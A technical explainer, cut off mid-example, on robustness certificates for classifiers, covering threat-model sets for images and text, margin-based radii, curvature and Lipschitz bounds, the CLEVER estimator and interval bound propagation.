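# Robustness certificates for classifiers beyond norm balls: from linear margins to paraphrased text

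## What does a robustness certificate promise?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the animal in them. With two classes, a modern classifier computes one score, whose sign gives the class. With more classes, it computes a score for each and picks the highest. The inputs at which the answer changes form the decision boundary. The margin is how far the scores are from changing the answer, measured by the absolute value of the score when there are two classes and by the gap between the top two scores when there are more.

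A change too small for a person to notice can carry an input across the boundary between two classes. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea in part to work on linear spam filters in 2004. Interest grew after 2013, when two research groups independently used gradients (which show how to change each input number to move the classifier's score fastest) to construct such inputs for neural networks.

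None of this is precise until someone states what the adversary may do. The threat model is the set of changed inputs that the adversary may present in place of the original $x$. Call it $S(x)$. For a photograph it might contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 1% of the brightness range. A certificate at $x$ is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x),$$

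where $f(x)$ is the class that the classifier picks. The proof concerns one input at a time. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave early guarantees of this kind: for each input, a distance within which no change of any sort could alter the decision.

$S(x)$ is usually infinite, so nobody can prove the statement by checking every member. In their survey *SoK* (2020), Li, Xie and Li instead minimise, over $S(x)$, the current class's score minus each rival's score. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the classifier's answer cannot change anywhere in $S(x)$. The exact minimum is often too hard to compute, but a proven lower bound is enough if it is positive.

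### Failed attacks and stable mistakes

An alternative that takes less computation is to attack the classifier by searching $S(x)$ for a member that changes the answer. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at $x$, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is, because the search checked a finite number of points and a better search might find a member it missed.

Defences without certificates have a poor track record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined such defences from one machine-learning conference and found that 7 of 9 relied on an effect that made gradients useless to the attacker. Attacks that relied on gradients failed, but the adversarial examples still existed, and attacks that worked around the effect could find them. NIST describes a later study that bypassed 13 published defences.

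A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound, and the two can be far apart. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), one ordinarily trained text classifier had certificates for 0% of its inputs under a word-substitution threat model and about 50% accuracy under attack, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

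A certificate also leaves open whether the answer is right. The true class does not appear in the formula above. A spam filter that answers "legitimate" to every email has a valid certificate for every email under every threat model, and it is useless. For this reason researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which it also has a certificate. The difference matters in practice. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report a photograph classifier with certificates for 70.06% of test images but a certified accuracy of 56.08%. On roughly 14 images in 100, then, the proof established that a wrong answer was stable. (Definitions vary on this point: Li and colleagues write the true class into the certificate itself, so a stable mistake never earns one.)

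### Soundness, completeness and chance

A certification method is sound if the answer is constant over $S(x)$ whenever the method issues a certificate. It is complete if it issues a certificate whenever the answer is constant. A method must be sound, because otherwise its certificates may be false. An incomplete method can still be useful, but it leaves some robust inputs uncertified. When such a method does not certify an input, either some member of $S(x)$ changes the answer, or the method's bounds were too loose to rule that out.

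Most practical methods are incomplete because complete verification takes too much computation. It is NP-complete for common neural networks, so in practice running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Li and colleagues found that complete methods could not finish on large models within a day per input.

The soundness of a certification method must itself be established. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) treats soundness as a claim about every network the method might be applied to, which checks on a few architectures cannot prove. Rounding is another problem, because a computed bound could be positive only as a result of rounding error. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* addresses this by recomputing a set of its certificates with every step rounded outward, so that errors can only widen the bounds. None of the certificates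 changed.

A certificate can be deterministic, meaning it always holds, or probabilistic, meaning it holds except with a small probability that the user fixes beforehand, commonly 0.1%. The main probabilistic method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, takes the majority answer, and derives a certificate from the vote share. The certificate applies to this voting system, not to the original classifier used on its own. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, do not call probabilistic methods sound, but Zargarbashi and colleagues use the word for smoothing. The chance of failure comes from the method's own random draws, and the guarantee for a given input still covers every member of $S(x)$, including the worst one.

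A marginal guarantee is a good deal weaker. In the photograph experiment, smoothing took 2,000 runs of the model per image, 1,950 of them for the certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace those 1,950 runs with a single run of a lightweight test. They tune the test on sample data so that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% both pass it and have a changed answer. This guarantee is useful for a stream of inputs that resembles the sample, but it doesn't cover any particular image or class of images, and the failures might all be concentrated in one class.

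Many threat models come with a size, such as a distance or a number of edits. The certified radius is the largest size for which a proof has succeeded at an input. The true distance to the nearest change of answer may be much larger. Interpreting certified accuracy requires knowing the set and its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the best certified accuracy that Li and colleagues list up to August 2022 exceeded 93% when every pixel may change by up to 0.3. This is a strong result because changes of up to 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best certified accuracy was 40.06% for changes of only up to 8/255. The best classifiers kept more than 65% accuracy under strong attacks and exceeded 90% without an attack.

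When a certificate protects a running system, the defender sees only the changed input $x'$, not the original $x$, so the certificate must cover every original from which the adversary could have started. If a distance limits the changes, these are the same inputs the adversary could reach from $x'$, because $x$ is as far from $x'$ as $x'$ is from $x$. Text edits can be asymmetric. For example, if the adversary may insert words, the defender needs a certificate over deletions.

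### Why the standard set is a ball

Most of the literature takes $S(x)$ to be a norm ball: all inputs within a fixed distance $r$ of the original. A norm is a measure of a vector's length, and the usual family is

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the three $L_p$ distances in common use. $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate, and $L_0$ is the number of coordinates that changed.

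Balls are convenient because one number describes the set and distances are easy to reason about in a proof. Casadio and colleagues point out that, for images, every point in the space corresponds to a valid image, so a proof about the ball is a proof about images. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) add that if the ball is small enough, every image in it plausibly has the same true class as the original. Researchers can then score a classifier on any number of new inputs without asking a person to label them.

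The ball is a much less convincing model of what people see or what attackers do. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change in every one of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues inferred the same norm-ball rules from well over fifty papers and found no real system for which an attacker would have to keep changes imperceptible. They also tested a digit classifier that nobody had broken inside its own ball, drawing a line across the image at a random angle on each try. The digit stayed legible, and it took a median of six tries to make the classifier err. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) defends the ball more narrowly, as a way of giving nearby points the same label that was never meant to model human perception. That seems fair, but it means a certificate over a ball has the same narrow scope.

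### Why text needs other sets

Sentences do not form a continuous space. There is no word halfway between "good" and "fine", and *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) observes that a reader can see any change to a text, so changes cannot be required to be invisible. The natural requirement is that they preserve the meaning.

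The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) uses the film review "the movie was good". Adding "not" reverses its meaning, while "an enjoyable thriller" expresses much the same opinion with no words in common. A paraphrase has different wording but the same meaning for the task at hand, and it may change any number of words. Casadio and colleagues give an example with legal stakes, a chatbot that must admit to being a machine whether a user asks "Are you a Robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?"

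Attack programs that try to preserve a text's meaning often change it. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), human judges examined the output of two leading synonym-swapping attacks and found that the meaning had often changed. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, cite another attack whose designers reported a changed meaning in 56.5% of cases. If $S(x)$ contains texts with a different meaning, a certificate over it may require the classifier to give a wrong answer.

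Numbers re-enter through the way neural networks process text. An encoder $e$ turns a text into a vector, its embedding, and a readout turns the embedding into a score. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, write the two-class case as

$$s(x) = w^\top e(x) + b,$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are fixed numbers. The encoder can be as complicated as one likes, but the last step is linear, and for that step the margin converts directly into a distance.

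Embeddings make it possible to draw balls and boxes around sentences as well. But almost no vector inside such a shape is the embedding of an actual text, and two texts with opposite meanings can have embeddings close together. A stable embedding is also not necessarily useful. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the extreme case of an encoder that maps every text to the same vector, which is unaffected by rewording but useless.

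Embeddings can also be used to judge paraphrases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use two encoders. One produces the target embedding, which the classifier uses. The other produces a reference embedding, and a rewording counts as a paraphrase if its reference embedding lies within a set distance, called the semantic budget, of the original's.

| Set $S(x)$ | What membership means | Can a program check it? |
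|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | $x'$ lies within distance $r$ of $x$ | Yes, by computing one distance |
| Parameterised image change | $x'$ is $x$ after a known operation, such as a rotation by an angle within a fixed range | Yes if the angle is known; otherwise the program must search for an angle that produces $x'$ |
| Synonym list | Each word of $x'$ is the original word or an entry on that word's list | Yes, word by word; whether the entries fit the sentence is a separate matter |
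| Edit distance | At most $k$ insertions, deletions or replacements of characters or words turn $x$ into $x'$ | Yes, by a standard algorithm that ignores meaning |
| Region of embedding space | The embedding of $x'$ falls inside a chosen shape | Yes for a given text; listing all the texts inside is infeasible |
| Paraphrases accepted by a reference embedding | The reference embeddings of $x$ and $x'$ differ by no more than the semantic budget | Yes for a given text; the distance is only a proxy for meaning |

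Even when a program can test any member of a set instantly, the set may be too large to check in full. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight listed synonyms, the set has $9^{20}$ members, about $10^{19}$. The lists also assume that the substitutes preserve meaning. *S-GBT* (2026) fills each list with the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska warn that "good" and "bad" can be close neighbours there.

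The table has no row for the set of all texts with the same meaning as $x$, which is the set we would most like to certify. Gilmer and colleagues saw no obvious function that could decide whether a change preserves content, and without such a function, a proof has no formal $S(x)$ to cover. A certificate for reworded text therefore always covers a substitute set, and its value depends on how many real paraphrases that set contains.

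## How does a margin become a guarantee, and what does linearising a neural network give?

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ contains a fixed weight for each input number and $b$ is an offset. Its decision boundary is flat (a line for two inputs, a plane for three, a hyperplane for more), so we can compute the distance from $x$ to the boundary exactly.

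Suppose the adversary adds a change $\delta$ to $x$. The score moves by $w\cdot\delta$, so reaching the boundary requires $|w\cdot\delta| = |s(x)|$. Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of a given length can move the score:

$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

Here $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of $w$, which is the most that a change of length one in the $p$-norm can move the score. Putting the two statements together gives

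$$\|\delta\|_p \ge \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Any shorter change preserves the sign of the score, so the right-hand side is a certified radius. It is also the largest possible one, because some $\delta$ always turns Hölder's inequality into an equality and takes the input exactly to the boundary, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) points out.

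Take $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $x=(3,2)$. The score is $9+8-5=12$, and the radius depends on how one measures the change.

| Length of the change | Dual norm of $w$ | Certified radius | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ($L_2$) | $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ | $12/5=2.4$ | $(1.56,\ 0.08)$ |
| Maximum norm ($L_\infty$) | $3+4=7$ | $12/7\approx1.71$ | $(9/7,\ 2/7)$ |
| Sum norm ($L_1$) | $\max(3,4)=4$ | $12/4=3$ | $(3,\ -1)$ |

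Under the Euclidean norm, the adversary's best move is directly opposite to $w$. Under the maximum norm, changing the second coordinate by as much as the first does not make the perturbation larger, so the adversary moves both by the full amount allowed. Under the sum norm, the adversary changes only the coordinate with the larger weight.

The geometric margin, which is the score divided by the norm of the weights, is more useful than the raw score because multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten raises the score from 12 to 120 but leaves every radius unchanged. The number of inputs also affects how the radii compare. For a 784-pixel image with weights of equal size, the sum of the weights' absolute values is $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times their Euclidean norm, so the $L_\infty$ radius is 1/28 of the Euclidean radius.

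With several classes, the current class $c$ has a flat boundary with each rival $j$, and the weights of that boundary are $w_c-w_j$. The certified radius is the smallest of the distances:

$$\min_{j\ne c}\ \frac{s_c(x)-s_j(x)}{\|w_c-w_j\|_q}.$$

The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. If the runner-up has a gap of 2 and a weight difference of norm 1, its boundary is at distance 2. A third class with a gap of 3 and a weight difference of norm 6 has its boundary at distance 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko also handle inputs with limits, such as pixels that must stay between 0 and 1. These limits rule out some changes, so they can increase the distance but not reduce it.

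For the text classifiers described earlier, which put a linear readout on top of an encoder, the same formula gives the distance from a sentence's embedding to the boundary. It does not measure how far a rewording moves the embedding.

### Replacing the weights with a gradient

A neural network has no single $w$, but close to a given input it behaves roughly like a linear function. Write $g_j(x)=s_c(x)-s_j(x)$ for the gap between the current class and a rival. Its gradient $\nabla g_j(x)$ lists how fast the gap changes as each input number changes. (It is the difference of two rows of the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of all the scores.) For a small change,

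$$g_j(x+\delta)\approx g_j(x)+\nabla g_j(x)\cdot\delta.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\delta$, so the gradient can take the place of the weights. The predicted distance to the boundary is again the minimum over rivals $j$, this time of $g_j(x)/\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_q$. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the Euclidean version by replacing the curved boundary with a flat one that touches it.

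This is a first-order estimate, and it isn't a certificate, because nothing in it limits the error of the approximation. Consider a classifier with one input and the score

$$f(x)=1-x-2x^2,$$

evaluated at $x=0$ (here $f$ is the score itself). The score there is 1 and the slope is $-1$, so the estimate puts the flip at distance 1. The score actually reaches zero at $x=0.5$, because the slope steepens on the way, from $-1$ to $-3$. Anyone who treated the estimate as a guarantee would declare the answer stable at $x=0.75$, where the score is already $-0.875$.

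First-order estimates can also be too short. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compared them with flip distances found by direct optimisation. The estimates were much too short, except for inputs within about 0.01 of the boundary. An estimate that is too short is safe, but one cannot tell from the gradient at $x$ alone whether the estimate is too short or too long. The same study got much better distances by searching along the gradient direction until the class changed, so the direction may be useful even when the predicted length is badly off.

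*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an attack that uses the estimate repeatedly. At the current point, the attack linearises the score gap to every rival class, picks the rival whose linearised boundary is nearest, and moves to that boundary. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the class changes. It lengthens the final change by 2% to push it over the boundary. With two classes, this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

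On GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 31.3% test error, DeepFool changed the predicted class with perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length. An older attack that takes a single gradient step needed perturbations about 25 times as large. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were about the same size as those from an optimisation attack (2.3% against 2.4% of the image's length), but took about one second per image to find instead of more than fifty.

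Each such flip does change the class, so its length is an upper bound on the true distance, though possibly a loose one. On $f(x)=1-x-2x^2$, DeepFool's first step goes from 0 to 1, where the score is $-2$. The class has changed, so the attack stops there, at twice the necessary distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest change. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) attributes this to the search moving towards the boundary with nothing to keep it near the original input, and proposes steps biased back towards that input.

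One could try to repair the estimate by measuring the linear approximation's error. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) proves that, within a ball, the training loss changes by at most the amount the gradient predicts plus $\gamma$, the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball. This would support a certificate if $\gamma$ were known, but the experiments estimate it with a 50-step search, which, like an attack, can miss the worst point. Robust training does make the approximation better. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that the linearity error of robustly trained models was about two orders of magnitude below that of an ordinary one. However, that figure is an average over random changes, so it doesn't bound the error for changes an adversary chooses.

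### Staying inside one activation region

The local linear approximation is exact for ReLU networks, at least for a short distance. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes $\max(0,t)$, so it passes on a positive input unchanged (on) and otherwise outputs zero (off). When the on/off pattern is fixed, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so it is linear. The inputs that share one pattern form an activation region with flat sides, and some neuron switches at each side.

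Croce and colleagues turn this into a certificate with two distances. Let $d_B$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest side of its region, and $d_D$ the distance to the nearest decision boundary of the linear function that holds inside the region. The formula for a linear classifier gives both. If $d_D\le d_B$, the linear function still holds at the nearest point of that boundary, so $d_D$ is the exact distance to the nearest change in the predicted class. If $d_B$ is smaller, the linear function holds throughout the ball of radius $d_B$ and does not change sign there, so $d_B$ is a certified radius, though it may be small. The smaller of the two distances is therefore always certified, and computing it takes little more work than running the network once.

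For example, let the score be $2-\max(0,x)-3\max(0,x-1)$ and take $x=0.5$. The first neuron is on and the second is off, so the score is 1.5 and the slope is $-1$. Dividing the score by the size of the slope gives a first-order estimate of 1.5 for the distance to the class boundary. The linear region around $x$ runs from 0 to 1, which certifies a radius of 0.5. Past $x=1$ the second neuron switches on and the slope becomes $-4$, so the class changes at $x=1.25$, 0.75 from the starting point.

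In ordinary networks, only a tiny part of this is certified. Croce and colleagues trained nine networks in the usual way on handwritten digits, traffic signs and pictures of clothing, and the nearest flip lay inside the linear region for 0% to 1.12% of test images. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, explain why the regions are so small. Every neuron adds a surface where it switches, and $d_B$ is the distance to the closest of these surfaces, so it shrinks as neurons are added. They proved that for randomly initialised networks the average distance is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. In trained digit classifiers they measured roughly 0.4 to 1.5 divided by that number, which is 0.0004 to 0.0015 for 1,000 neurons. By comparison, Croce and colleagues test digit classifiers against Euclidean changes of 0.3.

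Networks use far fewer linear regions than they could. The maximum number grows exponentially with the number of layers and input dimensions, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) recounts, whereas Hanin and Rolnick found that the number along a line through input space stays close to the number of neurons. Even that many regions leave little room around each input. A nearby edge is not evidence of fragility, because the score is continuous across the edge and the slope on the other side may be almost the same. The certified distance is short only because the linear argument stops at the edge.

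Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training for inputs that lie close to a side of their region or to a decision boundary. For two fully connected traffic-sign networks, the share of images whose flip distance is known exactly rose to 99.97% and 94.86%. The share was about 10% for clothing, at most 0.2% for digits, and practically zero for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

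The enlarged regions also make exact verification faster. An exact solver has to consider both settings of every neuron that might switch inside the ball, and larger regions leave fewer such neurons. With a limit of two minutes per image, the solver spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 digits with an ordinary network, which means it ran out of time on nearly every one. With the penalised networks, it took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

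The exact distances also let researchers check how close attacks come to the smallest change that flips a prediction. Croce and colleagues knew this minimum for 12,596 of 12,630 images on one traffic-sign network. A leading attack by Carlini and Wagner found changes at least 10% larger than necessary for 2,330 of them, and the worst was 235% larger.

### Bounding the curvature

Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, have no regions, and their gradient changes gradually. A limit on how fast it changes is enough to repair the first-order estimate. Let $K$ be a number such that moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the gradient of the score gap by at most $Kt$. Write $m$ for the margin $g(x)$ and $G$ for the length of the gradient at $x$. After a distance $t$ the gap can be falling at a rate of at most $G+Kt$, and adding this up over a path of length $r$ gives

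$$g(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m-Gr-\tfrac12Kr^2 \qquad\text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2\le r.$$

Every $r$ that keeps the right-hand side above zero is certified. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, solve for the limit and extend it to any $p$-norm. In the Euclidean case it is

$$r^*=\frac{-G+\sqrt{G^2+2Km}}{K}=\frac{2m}{G+\sqrt{G^2+2Km}}.$$

The second form shows that the certified radius is always smaller than the first-order estimate $m/G$ and approaches it as $K$ goes to zero. For $f(x)=1-x-2x^2$ at 0, both $m$ and $G$ are 1, and the second derivative is $-4$ everywhere, so $K=4$ is a valid bound. This bound certifies every radius below $(-1+3)/4=0.5$, exactly the distance at which the prediction flips. The looser bound $K=12$ also gives a sound certificate, but only for radii below $(-1+5)/12=1/3$.

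The gradient term is necessary even when the function looks flat. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) tested a published radius that relied on the flatness of the training loss. According to the formula, no change shorter than 0.0299 would raise the loss by more than 0.0001, but a change of length 0.01 raised it by 0.00232, about 23 times the tolerance.

$K$ must also hold at every point the path might pass through. A ReLU network's second derivative is zero at almost every input, but its gradient jumps at the boundaries between its linear regions. No finite $K$ therefore exists in general, and setting $K=0$ would give the uncertified estimate again.

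Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced certificates of this type for deep networks. They minimise half the squared distance from $x$ plus a multiple of the score gap, instead of using the closed formula. The curvature bound determines which multiples make this problem convex, so that it has no false minima, and each solution then gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If the best solution lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest point where the classification flips. That happened for 44.17% of digit images with a two-layer network trained to have low curvature, and for 2.24% with an ordinary one.

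Finding a good $K$ is difficult. Singla and Feizi compute it from the weights by multiplying the norms of successive layers, which amounts to assuming that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, and in the direction that the next layer stretches most. This rarely happens with real inputs. If the assumption overstates the stretching by a factor of 2 at each of five layers, the product is 32 times too large. The curvature bound uses the square of this product, so $K$ can be about 1,000 times too large. For large $K$ the certified radius is roughly $\sqrt{2m/K}$, so it would be about 32 times too small.

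Their results on digits show the effect of depth. The table compares their certificate with CROWN, a bound-propagation method that computes limits on each layer's values in turn, on the same sigmoid networks. The certified share is the fraction of correctly classified images certified for Euclidean changes of 0.5.

| Layers | Mean radius from curvature, ordinary training | Mean radius from CROWN, ordinary training | Certified from curvature, ordinary training | Certified from curvature, with curvature penalty |
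|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 54.17% | 83.53% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 0% | 88.33% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0% | 89.61% |

For the ordinary four-layer network, CROWN proves a mean radius about 43 times as large as the curvature certificate does. Both methods are sound, so the curvature certificate must greatly understate the network's stability, because $K$ is a loose bound. Computing $K$ only for the neighbourhood of $x$ helped with two layers but made no significant difference with more. Adding $K$ to the training objective worked much better and lowered the four-layer network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Unless stated otherwise, these certificates from Singla and Feizi rule out only a switch to the runner-up class, and as the linear case showed, another class may be closer.

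On harder images, the penalty can substantially reduce plain accuracy. Entesari and colleagues tighten $K$ with better layer-by-layer bounds and by fixing one end of every comparison at $x$. Even with these bounds, their ordinary networks had a certified accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 photographs for Euclidean changes of up to 36/255. Training for low curvature raised this to 49.53% for a convolutional network, but its plain accuracy fell from 79.95% to 61.15%. A fully connected network reached a certified accuracy of 52.09% with no loss of plain accuracy, which was only 61.89% to begin with.

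The same curvature bound can also prove, without running an attack, that a flip exists. This works when the gap must fall below zero even if the curvature is as unfavourable to the adversary as $K$ allows. Entesari and colleagues combined both kinds of proof to place one network's robust accuracy between 47.16% and 49.74%.

Using higher derivatives can make the estimate more accurate. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses the actual second derivatives at $x$ and bounds only how fast they change, which leaves an error that grows with $r^3$. For $f(x)=1-x-2x^2$ that error is zero, so the method would recover 0.5 without a guess at $K$. The gain is greatest for small radii, so the method splits the input set into many small pieces and bounds each one. On a drone controller, the method cut the number of pieces from about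 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a stricter tolerance, it hardly changed the running time. The controller has six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so it is far smaller than a modern text encoder.

The problem is much easier for a readout. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* bounds the curvature of a softmax readout's loss by a quarter of the squared largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. No smaller bound that depends only on this distance is valid. The resulting certificate covers every sufficiently small change to the embedding. Extending it to the input requires a proven Lipschitz constant for the encoder, which limits how fast the embedding can change as the input changes. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a large margin gives no information about robustness unless this constant is known and small.

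## What makes a local approximation hold over a whole region?

A first-order estimate uses the gradient at one point, but the gradient can change on the way to the decision boundary. A certificate needs a limit that holds at every point the adversary can reach. Researchers obtain one by bounding the gradient over a ball, by tracking the range of every neuron through the network, or by adding noise to the input and counting how often the answer stays the same.

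### The steepest slope in a ball

Hein and Andriushchenko replace the gradient at $x$ with the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around $x$. As before, let $g_j=s_c-s_j$ be the gap between the current class and a rival $j$. For a ball $B_p(x,R)$ of radius $R$, define

$$L_j(R)=\max_{y\in B_p(x,R)}\|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q .$$

Their theorem states that if the scores have continuous derivatives, the predicted class is the same for every change $\delta$ with

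$$\|\delta\|_p<\min\Big\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)},\ R\Big\}.$$

The proof is short. Suppose some $\delta$ of length at most $R$ closes the gap to rival $j$, so that $g_j(x+\delta)\le 0$. Adding up the slope along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$ gives

$$g_j(x)\ \le\ -\int_0^1\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt\ \le\ \|\delta\|_p\int_0^1\|\nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\|_q\,dt\ \le\ \|\delta\|_p\,L_j(R).$$

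The second step is Hölder's inequality, and the third holds because the whole line lies inside the ball. So $\delta$ must have length at least $g_j(x)/L_j(R)$ to close the gap. The cap at $R$ is necessary because $L_j(R)$ bounds gradients only inside the ball. Any $R$ gives a valid certificate, so we can choose the $R$ that gives the largest one. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so a large enough $R$ gives the exact distance to the boundary.

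In the earlier example, $f(x)=1-x-2x^2$ at $x=0$, the slope is $-1-4x$. The steepest slope within distance $R$ therefore has size $1+4R$, and the theorem certifies the smaller of $1/(1+4R)$ and $R$. The first falls as $R$ grows, so the best choice of $R$ makes the two equal. Solving $4R^2+R-1=0$ gives $R=(\sqrt{17}-1)/8\approx0.39$. The first-order estimate was 1, and the true distance is 0.5. The curvature bound gave exactly 0.5 because it allowed the slope to steepen gradually, whereas this theorem assumes the steepest slope, about 2.56, along the entire path.

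$L_j(R)$ is hard to find because it is a maximum over a ball with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Hein and Andriushchenko derive a formula that bounds it for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. Inside the ball, the input to a hidden neuron can shift by at most $R$ times the norm of its weights, which limits how steep its activation can become. The same technique works in principle for deeper networks, but it has to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows rapidly.

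A single Lipschitz constant for the entire input space would also work, but the resulting guarantee is usually needlessly loose. A good classifier is nearly flat within a class and steep between classes, and a global constant applies the steepest slope everywhere. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local Lipschitz bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global ones.

A global Lipschitz constant is much more useful if the designer keeps it small from the start. If no layer can increase the distance between two of its inputs, neither can the whole network. A change of Euclidean length $t$ then moves the vector of scores by at most $t$ and the gap between any two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,t$, so the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ is a certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that computing this certificate takes only one run of the network. However, the constraint on the layers restricts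 which networks one may train.

### Why CLEVER gives a score and not a proof

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to make the local theorem practical for large networks by estimating $L_j(R)$ from samples. Their method, CLEVER, draws 1,024 random points from the ball, computes the gradient norm at each, and keeps the largest. It repeats this 500 times. Extreme value theory shows that if the largest of many independent draws has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Because the gradient norm has a finite maximum in the ball, CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end. It fits this distribution to the 500 maxima and takes its upper end as the estimate of $L_j(R)$. The score is the gap divided by this estimate, capped at the ball's radius.

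The distribution fitted the sampled maxima well in statistical tests on nearly all images. But the theorem needs a limit on the gradient's size at every point in the region, including those that weren't sampled. An ImageNet photograph in these experiments has 150,528 input numbers, so half a million random points can easily miss a small region where the gradient is much larger.

The experiments show that the CLEVER score can be too high. A valid lower bound on the flip distance cannot exceed the length of any change that flips the class, but on the image classifier Inception-v3, CLEVER exceeded the length of a successful attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the attack's target class. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, and they present CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound.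 The score can help compare networks, but it cannot certify any one input.

Goodfellow (2018) made the general objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Some networks have scores shaped like a staircase, for instance because they first round the input. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so the classifier looks perfectly stable at the sampled points, although a single jump may change the class. A true staircase violates the theorem's assumption of continuous derivatives, but replacing each jump with a steep, smooth ramp satisfies it, and random samples can still miss the ramps. The CLEVER team replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This helps when the tester knows which step hides the gradient, but the result still depends on random samples.

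### Passing ranges through the layers

Bound propagation starts with a range for each input number and, without sampling, computes layer by layer a range that must contain each neuron's value. It then computes a lower limit on the predicted class's score minus each other class's score. If all these limits are positive, the predicted class cannot change for any input within the starting ranges.

In interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues popularised in 2018, each range is a plain interval. If the inputs to an affine layer $Wx+b$ lie in intervals with centres $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the output intervals have centres $W\mu+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values cover the worst case, in which every input moves in the direction that shifts a given output furthest. A ReLU then turns the interval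 $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose score is

$$s=3.5-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

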